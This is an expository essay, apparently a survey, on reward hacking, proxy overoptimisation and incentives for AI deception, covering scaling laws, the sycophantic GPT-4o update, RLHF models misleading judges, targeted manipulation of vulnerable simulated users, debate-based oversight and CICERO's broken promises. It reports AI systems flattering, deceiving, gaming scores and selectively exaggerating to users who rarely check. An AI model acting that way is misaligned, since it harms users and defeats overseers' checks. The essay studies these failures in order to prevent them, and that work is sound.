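In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine whose score covers only some of the things a person cares about. In their example, a company that recommends online content cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the company rewards the machine only for revenue and engagement.

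Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine does what the company hoped, because small losses in diversity and well-being bring large gains in revenue and engagement. Later the losses outweigh the gains, and by the time the score reaches its maximum, true utility is lower than at the start.

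The loss stops there because the ignored attributes cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where they can fall further. It assumes that

1. more of any attribute is better for the person but uses up more of the limited resources,
2. pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad,
3. the score rises with every attribute it includes and ignores at least one, and
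4. the machine continues until the score is as high as it can get.

Under these assumptions, if an ignored attribute can fall far enough, the machine eventually reduces the person's utility to any given level, however low. The second assumption usually holds when returns diminish, but it would fail if extra comfort could always make up for a further loss of freedom. A hedonist with a perfect measure of pleasure would reject the third assumption, because on her view the score ignores nothing. The fourth is the least realistic, since no developer trains a system to the limit.

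### A score that gets the order right

Optimising a measure that omits something people value does not always harm them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise its score and leave her worse off. If she rewards it only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though she would prefer to have those two clean.

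Skalse and colleagues call a score hackable if some change in behaviour can raise the score while lowering the true reward. They prove that when a system can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, a score is unhackable only if it is the same for all behaviour or ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does.

| What the assistant does | True benefit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user | 10 | 10 |
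| Gives information | 6 | 3 |
| Flatters the user | 0 | 0 |
| Coaches or flatters, with equal probability | 5 | 5 |

The score ranks coaching, information and flattery correctly by benefit. But an assistant that switches at random between coaching and flattery scores higher on average than one that gives information (5 against 3), while benefiting people less (5 against 6). For the score to be safe to optimise, it must also reflect how much the options differ in benefit. Well-being surveys may not meet this requirement, because equal steps on their scales may not be equally valuable.

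Ruling out low-scoring behaviour does not help, because the theorem still applies to whatever remains. It is more useful to limit the system to a fixed list of behaviours, since a safe score that differs from the true reward then generally exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this second result by requiring the behaviours to differ along more than one dimension. With only two options, for example, a safe score that is not constant must rank them in the same order as the true reward.

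*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard of safety too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it arguably is. Under this standard, a dishwashing robot's score is hackable if the robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no robot will learn to do that while being trained to wash dishes. The theorem shows that almost no measure of benefit is guaranteed to be safe to optimise, but it does not show how often training will find behaviour that hacks the measure.

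### How true reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the damage grows with training. Human ratings were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then either selected replies that the smaller models scored highly or trained a model to produce such replies, and scored the results with the gold model.

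They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero if a model's probabilities have not changed and grows as the model favours outputs it used to produce rarely. Its square root is d. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score followed the curve

true reward = d(α − βd).

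Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward rises to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls back to its starting value at d = 10. The small model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

Best-of-n sampling could hardly reach the peak of this curve, because the peak is at d = 5, which means choosing among about 200 billion replies. With a worse reward model, β might be 0.25. The peak would then be at d = 2, or about 150 replies, and choosing among about 24 million would leave no gain. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

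They offer two explanations for the shape. The first is noise. Suppose 60% of the variation in a score reflects real differences between replies and the rest is random. If both parts follow a bell curve, replies that score one point above the mean are on average only 0.6 points better. Noise makes progress slower than it looks, but it cannot make the true reward fall. The second explanation, which probably accounts for the fall, is that some replies are unlike any that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its data, it may go on rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

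Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, when GPT-4, rather than the gold model, judged the outputs.

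### Newer measurements

These curves came from GPT-3-era models, and later work has revised the findings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall in true reward inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect score doesn't always cause this pattern. A score that is always five points too high still ranks every reply correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring reply does no harm. Under other conditions, the true reward can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

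Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. They prove that, under their assumptions, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true reward among possible replies, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of replies relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling that the data impose from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The amount of optimisation worth allowing only about doubles, from 7.6 to 14.5.

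This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train on benefit, because with a thousandth of the data, the ceiling is still 72% as high. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, the predicted dependence on data explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. But in the noisy version of those tests, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true ranking, whereas comparing two people's well-being weeks after they received different replies would often be little better than tossing a coin to decide which reply was better. Under the proof, the achievable gain can shrink as noise increases.

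A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how well it works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories with judges that either gave a verdict immediately or wrote out their reasoning first. The judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the gold model on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the models they trained reached a lower peak than those trained by the immediate judges.

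In the main comparison, the writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 300 points means winning about 85% of comparisons. It finished behind a writer trained by an untrained version of the same judge, which scored 542. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a developer choosing a judge of benefit should test the models it trains as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

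All these experiments used a model in place of human raters. The gold judge of stories, for example, matched Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The curves therefore measure the gap between a score and a simulated rater's judgement, and do not include any further gap between what raters approve of and what benefits them.

### Health costs and a boat race

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on each Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Black patients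 therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients whose scores qualified them automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Closing the gap would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing the program on its own target, cost, would not have revealed this bias, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. When the researchers and the manufacturer predicted a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. The program did harm by accurately predicting the wrong quantity, even though nothing in this case searched for ways to exploit the measure.

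Training a system to maximise a measure can widen the gap between that measure and the benefit it stands for. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. Its boat caught fire and hit other boats, but it scored on average about 20% higher than human players. The designers had assumed that anyone who collected points would also race, which was true of human players.

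### Approval at the moment of asking

A score can also measure the right thing at the wrong time. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training. These clicks recorded what users thought of a reply when they read it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some of the company's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. The company later promised to block releases over such warnings even when the metrics look good.

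Experiments give better evidence about what flattery does to people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. The researchers then randomly assigned people to sycophantic or less sycophantic models, and in one experiment participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People assigned to the sycophantic model were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

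In that experiment, higher ratings went with worse results for the relationship, so training on the ratings would have favoured the more harmful model. The study measured people's intentions soon after the chat, so it doesn't show whether they had made up with the other person a month later. The "dependence" in its title refers mainly to trust and willingness to return.

Anderson and colleagues worry most about harm that builds up over many conversations, which a test of single replies would miss. They cite press reports of users who developed delusions over days or weeks of chatting. In one account, the user asked for a sanity check and mentioned mounting stress, but the assistant continued in the same enthusiastic tone. We cannot tell from these reports how common such cases are or whether the assistant caused them. But they describe situations in which agreeable replies could each receive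 a good rating while the person gets steadily worse.

Clicks and time spent raise a similar problem on social media. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues had about 800 Twitter users rate posts chosen by the site's engagement-based algorithm and posts from a simple chronological feed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% showed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but the researchers warn that it might also strengthen echo chambers.

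### Changing the person who gives the score

A system that talks to the people who score it can also raise its score by changing what they believe or want.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how training a model on human feedback affects what people believe. They recruited people to judge the model's answers to reading-comprehension and programming questions within three to ten minutes. After training, the model convinced the judges more often but was no more accurate. Although nobody had asked the model to mislead them, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. Judges with more time might have caught more of the errors, but ordinary users rarely spend ten minutes checking a reply.

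Optimising for user feedback can teach a model to manipulate the people who are easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful or manipulative replies. The model learned to recognise and manipulate those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, while treating everyone else properly. In one conversation it told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the working week. An audit of randomly chosen conversations could easily miss such behaviour. Extra safety training and filtering out bad examples with a second model sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how many real people would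 reward such replies.

A change in what someone wants is harder to judge, because it may not give her any false beliefs. Suppose a woman who likes balanced news would rate a month of it 6 out of 10. If an app fed her angry commentary instead, she would come to enjoy it and rate the month 9, though by her present standards it deserves a 3. A system that scores each month by the tastes she has at the end will change her tastes. One that scores by her present tastes will leave them alone, but it will also assign no value to helping her enjoy an unfamiliar kind of music or a life without cigarettes.

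Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compare eight ways of choosing which of a person's successive preferences to serve. Each one either gives the system a reason to influence people in ways they would not want or makes it so cautious that it avoids useful influence too. An objective list theory, whose standard does not depend on what the person wants, would avoid this problem in practice only if the developer measured the listed goods without relying on answers that the system can influence.

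### Limiting, combining and updating measures

Defenders of proxies can reply that these failures need a lot of optimisation, and that a modest amount usually helps. The measured curves mostly support them, since true reward generally rises before it falls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also supports them, although it is meant mainly as a warning. It considers scores that depend only on outcomes. Such a score lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, and a benefit objective has the same appeal. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises any fixed score of this kind will cause a catastrophe, because a safe score would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. A much less capable system, such as a robot that acts at random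 and falls over, would do little harm. The paper also proves that limiting the system's capability by the right amount makes it useful as well as safe. These results concern a system that knows how its environment works and finds the best plan for its score, and the paper does not show how close any existing system comes to that.

Developers usually limit optimisation with a penalty on the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Training ended at a lower divergence, but the true reward at that divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that the result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, developers still have to know where to stop, and they can't tell from the training score because it keeps rising.

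That calls for a second measure that plays no part in training. Randomised trials of well-being are too expensive for scoring individual replies, but they could serve as this second measure. A developer could save ten versions of a model during training, give each to 392 people and release the version whose users reported the highest well-being. Choosing the best of ten optimises the survey score only weakly, equivalent to a KL divergence of 1.4. Such a trial would detect only fairly large differences between versions and would have to last long enough for the harm to appear. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend training with a learned reward only in a controlled setting and validating the result before anyone uses it.

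Another approach is to score each reply with several reward models and use the lowest score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues found that this almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and did the same in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), because all the models in a group sometimes made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely with measures of benefit. For example, if a person never discovered a friend's deception, five reward models trained on the same self-reports would all miss it.

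Developers can also update the measure as the system changes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can keep gaining if she regularly changes the score to cover whatever currently matters most to her. This works only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If it might sacrifice much of something she values for a tiny gain in score, her safest choice is to switch it off immediately. They also show that she eventually reaches the best possible outcome if she keeps choosing suitable attributes to trade and the machine leaves every ignored attribute unchanged, although a machine cannot easily protect attributes that nobody has listed.

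For chatbots, updating the reward model means collecting new ratings of the latest model's replies and retraining on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds should add βd log k to the true reward. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 8, the true reward would be about 1.3 after one round and 5.8 after four. They expected the formula to break down if the rounds became too short.

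In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated rater. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, and using the data from every round worked much better than using only the latest. But for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice, because models that continued from an over-optimised round often failed to recover.

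New ratings correct a reward model that inaccurately predicts its raters' judgements, but they cannot correct mistakes in the judgements themselves. If the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment had rated another thousand answers under the same time limit, they would have approved many of the same errors, and the updated reward model would have learned to reward them.

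## When winning makes deception pay

A model can learn to mislead the people who rate it even when it has no rival to beat. The argument that competition makes this worse has four premises:

1. Whether a system wins depends on what someone believes.
2. Some false beliefs would help it win.
3. People often fail to notice that a belief is false, or notice too late to change the result.
4. Training makes whatever wins more likely.

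When all four conditions hold, training a system to win will push it towards deception, even if nobody intends this. But some contests don't depend on anyone's beliefs, and a system's reward can depend on what people believe even when it isn't competing with anyone.

### Contests that depend on belief

Training a system to win does not always reward deception. AlphaZero, a game engine that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, became stronger than any human without deceiving anyone about the score. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules decide who has won. But a shop's adviser wins when a customer buys, and that depends on what the customer believes about the product. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) makes a similar distinction. In a dispute about algebra or a Go position, the most convincing answer is also the most accurate,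 but in a dispute about restaurants or immigration policy, a compelling lie could defeat the right answer.

In some contests, a player can gain by misleading the opponent even though the rules decide the winner. Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would invade at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. A program trained on games with hidden information, such as poker, could likewise learn to bluff.

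### Why deception needs a credulous listener

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can tell a listener when their interests partly conflict. They modeled what economists call cheap talk, in which the listener cannot verify the speaker's messages and sending them does not directly affect the speaker's payoff.

Suppose a television's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the salesman knows it. The customer wants to spend an amount equal to the quality, but the salesman earns commission and wants her to spend 0.1 more. If she believed any exact figure he gave, he would overstate the quality by 0.1. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add more, and she would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

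He can still credibly tell her whether the quality is above or below 0.3. If he says "below", she spends 0.15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", she spends 0.65. For a set of quality 0.3 he wants her to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. He prefers 0.15 for any worse set and 0.65 for any better one, so he gains nothing by lying. If he wants her to spend b more than she should, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, no dividing line exists, and he cannot credibly tell her anything.

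Sobel and Crawford show that, under their assumptions, the speaker always reveals only which interval the truth lies in. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, complete honesty is possible when speaker and listener have the same interests, but when their interests are directly opposed, the messages give the listener no useful information.

The customer in this model knows the salesman's incentives and discounts what he says, so he cannot systematically fool her. A conflict of interest therefore makes talk vague, but deceptive only if some listeners are too trusting.

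The theory implies that the Germans should have ignored the fake army. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) explains how such a trick can work if some players reason only a step or two ahead. Some of these players take messages at face value, while others assume that every message is a lie. Messages make no difference to the outcome if such players are rare, but if they are common, a shrewd sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind.

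A message can deceive even if it is true. In *Deceived while Rational?*, a lecture on the same subject, Crawford (2019) gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. A general lights campfires on the road where his army is waiting in ambush. His fleeing enemy assumes the fires are a trick, takes that road and walks into the trap. A penalty for false statements would not prevent this kind of deception.

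The lecture also reports an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer on how credulous people are. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose a number. Receivers did best by matching the true number, while senders did best if the receiver's choice was higher than the true number by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the version. When the difference was 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When it was 2, the theory predicts that receivers will ignore the message and always choose 3. In practice, senders exaggerated but were more truthful than predicted. Their partial honesty gave receivers a reason to listen, so exaggeration could mislead them. Receivers believed the messages too readily and tended to choose numbers that were too high.

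### How often someone has to check

Even a credulous customer may look something up. Suppose an exaggerated claim raises the adviser's chance of a sale by 0.15 if nobody checks it and lowers it by 0.40 if the customer catches it. If she checks with probability p, and always catches an exaggeration when she does, exaggerating changes the chance of a sale by

0.15 × (1 − p) − 0.40 × p = 0.15 − 0.55p.

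Exaggeration raises the chance of a sale when p, the share of claims customers check, is below 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. It raises the chance by 9.5 percentage points if customers check 10% of claims and lowers it by 7 points if they check 40%.

A high average rate of checking may not deter exaggeration. Suppose half the customers check 10% of claims and the other half check 70%, for an average of 40%. A model that exaggerated to everyone would lose sales, but one that could tell the groups apart could exaggerate only to the trusting half and gain 9.5 points with them. Training produced this kind of selectivity in Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users. A model could also learn to exaggerate only the features that are hard to check, such as how many years a screen will last, while stating its size accurately because the customer can measure it when it arrives.

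Checks also have to happen before the system gets its reward. Crawford's lecture describes a Merrill Lynch analyst who publicly kept a favourable rating on an internet company while its shares fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5. According to the regulator's complaint, he disparaged the company in an email to colleagues. He was banned from the industry for life and fined millions of dollars, but the case was settled only in 2003, after the dot-com bubble burst. Similarly, a customer who discovers an exaggeration after a month has no effect on an adviser trained on sales, unless the shop deducts returns from the adviser's score.

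Reputation can deter lies when people deal with the same speaker repeatedly, but it may not when the stakes are high enough. Crawford summarises a 1985 model by Sobel in which the listener does not know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies do too until a sufficiently important opportunity to lie comes along. A long record of honest advice about inexpensive products, such as toasters, may therefore be weak evidence of how an adviser would behave when selling something much more expensive.

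A shop can itself check the adviser's claims against its catalogue and filter out any that don't match. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of situations, from cheap talk, where speakers can lie without penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but cannot lie. Filtering moves the adviser closer to disclosure, although it could still fail to mention that a television has poor sound.

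If exaggeration raises a model's score, training will reinforce it, provided the model exaggerates often enough for the difference in scores to show. But training also reinforces honest ways of winning, such as asking what the customer needs. In El and Zou's simulation, most of Llama's extra sales came from something other than misrepresentation. Training that rewards exaggeration therefore pushes a model towards deception, but deception may not become its main way of winning.

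### Three rewards for the same adviser

Now suppose the shop rewards its adviser for the customer's true benefit. A purchase counts as +1 if it makes her better off and −1 if worse off. Customers who buy only because of an exaggeration end up worse off, while those who catch the exaggeration and leave would have been better off buying. Alternatively, the shop could reward the adviser for the rating the customer gives on the day. Suppose an exaggeration raises this rating by 1 point if she doesn't catch it and lowers it by 2 points if she does.

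| Reward | Change if she doesn't catch it | Change if she catches it | When exaggeration pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sale | +0.15 | −0.40 | When she checks less than 27% of the time |
| The buyer's true benefit | −0.15 | −0.40 | Never |
| The buyer's rating on the day | +1 | −2 | When she checks less than 33% of the time |

The exact thresholds depend on invented numbers, but the difference between the rewards does not. Sales and same-day ratings both depend on what the buyer believes before she has used the television, so a false belief can raise either. A contest doesn't have to reward deceiving the buyer. If a shop rewarded whichever of two advisers left its customers better off, and could measure this perfectly, neither adviser would gain by selling people the wrong television, though either might still gain by sabotaging the other.

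Training an AI to produce true benefit could still reward deception that helps the person deceived. A customer who wrongly distrusts a good television, for example, may be better off if the adviser exaggerates its merits. This cannot happen in the cheap-talk model, because the listener makes the best use of whatever she learns, but real customers don't always do so. A developer who objects to such deception would need to forbid it or count deception as a harm in itself, as some objective list theories do.

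### Paying a rival to expose lies

Competition can also discourage deception by giving someone a reason to look for false claims. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems, each trained to win, answer a question and take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

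In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, Bob suggests Bali, and Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the dispute to something the judge can assess, so she does not have to compare everything about the two places.

A mathematical example shows how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. Suppose Alice must say how many primes there are below a trillion, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the counts for the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. They then split the disputed half in the same way, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fairly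 quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They describe this as an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment on handwritten digits. A classifier that saw only six pixels of each image was right 59.4% of the time, but 88.9% of the time when competing agents chose the pixels.

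In the shop, a rival adviser could do the checking, but it would have to notice an exaggeration and convince the customer. If it succeeded at each step half the time, it would expose only 25% of exaggerations, which is below the 27% threshold. The rival could also win by making false accusations. Suppose that 20% of the time it persuades the customer that an honest claim is false, and each success lowers the adviser's chance of a sale by 0.40. An honest adviser's chance of a sale then falls by 0.08 on average, so exaggeration wins more sales than honesty until the customer catches (0.15 + 0.08)/0.55, or about 42%, of exaggerations.

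Kovařík and Carey argue that a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test the claim and penalise it. They therefore study debaters who say only true things but choose which facts to reveal. In their basic model, a debate leads to the truth if each side has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, but a shorter debate can leave the judge badly wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another difficulty, the obfuscated argument, which a dishonest debater makes so long and complicated that the honest one cannot refute it concisely.

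Experiments give debate some support. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges of debates between humans were often accurate, but warned that dishonest debaters may have missed stronger strategies. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, which fits the claim that lying is harder, yet their arguments for other positions were rated higher in quality. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier studies found that debate helped when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, but helped less in fields such as mathematics and coding.

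In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar science and technology. Participants chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate readers' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people who questioned a single AI system arguing for one statement did not improve. The gain is encouraging, but the final accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance.

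Judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) that manipulative rhetoric shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

Unlike those two 2026 studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained its debaters to win. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. When they trained a solver without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

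This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the criticisms. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for nuance. Kenton's team also describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. False accusations, as in the shop example, are therefore a practical risk. Rewarding a rival for exposing lies makes honesty the better strategy only if the judge can reject bad criticisms as well as bad answers.

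### Wolves, dogs and adversarial minds

Estep and his colleagues worry that competition could shape a system's whole character. In The Boston Globe, they argue that competition is the main driver of evolution and has given animals adversarial minds. The most powerful learning systems are modelled on animal brains. Estep and his colleagues think such systems will probably develop aggression, territoriality and a drive for self-preservation if developers train them against adversaries on problems as complex as those in the real world. They also object to training chatbots to imitate human writing, because the people who wrote it evolved through the same kind of competition.

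They propose selecting for cooperation instead, as people did when they bred dogs from wolves. They add that cooperation within a group is not enough, because allies can work together to defeat someone else. The ideal system would benefit both people and AI.

Game engines are evidence against the simplest version of this argument. AlphaZero learned to win board games by playing an enormous number of them against itself, but nothing in that training required it to defend territory anywhere else. Estep and colleagues could reply that they are concerned about real-world problems, where ways to win include deceiving people and gaining resources. That is reasonable, but the outcome would then depend on which behaviour the task rewards, so competition alone would not be enough to produce an adversarial mind.

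The comparison with evolution is also loose. Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, so fear, aggression and self-preservation often help directly. A model does not have to survive or reproduce to get a high score in training. Self-preservation might still help it on a long task that it could not finish if switched off, but this would be true with or without an opponent.

Dog breeding shows that selection can produce friendlier behaviour, but it resembles training on approval more than training on benefit. Breeders chose animals whose behaviour they liked, and a dog has little ability to fake a good temperament for years to be bred. A language model can produce whatever its raters prefer to read. Estep and colleagues also acknowledge that AI systems, unlike dogs, might quickly surpass human abilities.

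### Maximisation without a rival

Some researchers think the main danger is strong reward maximisation itself, whether or not the system has a rival. On this view, a powerful learning or planning algorithm will find whatever earns the most reward, including methods its designers never considered. In one well-known case, an evolutionary algorithm produced a program for playing five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed, and it won by default. A similar flaw can appear in a task without an opponent. If a system is rewarded whenever a supervisor presses an "approve" button, it could earn reward by being helpful, by deceiving the supervisor or by threatening her.

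Rewarding cooperation or flourishing instead of victory would not solve this problem, because someone still has to decide how to score them. Good behaviour during training would not prove that a system will keep behaving well, either. A system that treats people well only because it is rewarded for doing so might stop when something else brings a greater reward, as the enemy does in Sobel's model.

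Competition can still be harmful under this view, because a rival can add a reason to exaggerate. The view also mainly concerns future systems that choose their actions by maximising reward. It applies less directly to language models, which get much of their behaviour from imitating human writing, but it becomes more relevant as reinforcement learning shapes more of what they do.

Strong maximisation also limits what the shop can conclude from the "never" in the table. That result applies when the adviser is rewarded for the buyer's true benefit, but the shop can reward only a measurement of that benefit, and a capable enough adviser might influence the measurement.

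## Experiments with models trained to win

Negotiation was one of the first settings for experiments on whether training a system to win makes it deceptive in practice. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls by chatting. Each agent had different, private values for the items, and its score was the total value of those it received. The agents first imitated human negotiations, then practised against another agent and learned from their scores. Some feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. Nobody had programmed this tactic, though the human examples may have contained it. Lewis and colleagues illustrated it with transcripts but did not measure how common it was.

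Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried to keep a later system honest. CICERO, which Meta described in *Science* in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than double the average of the human players. One part of CICERO, trained partly by playing against itself, planned its moves. Another part wrote messages to fit those plans. Meta trained this part on messages from human games, using only those classed as truthful. Meta described CICERO as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

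Peter Park and colleagues challenged this description in *AI Deception* (2024). In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues also found cases where it agreed to an alliance and later attacked its ally. Meta had not trained CICERO's messages to win games, but the messages served a planner that was trained to win. CICERO can send a promise that matches its plan, then break it when the planner finds a better move. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, and experienced players expect it, so the case is weak evidence of how a similar system would behave in a shop.

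### Three simulated contests

The simulated shop described earlier was one of three contests in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*. In the other two, the models wrote a short campaign speech from a candidate's biography or a social media post from a news article. El and Zou used two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 8 billion parameters each. Each contest had 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

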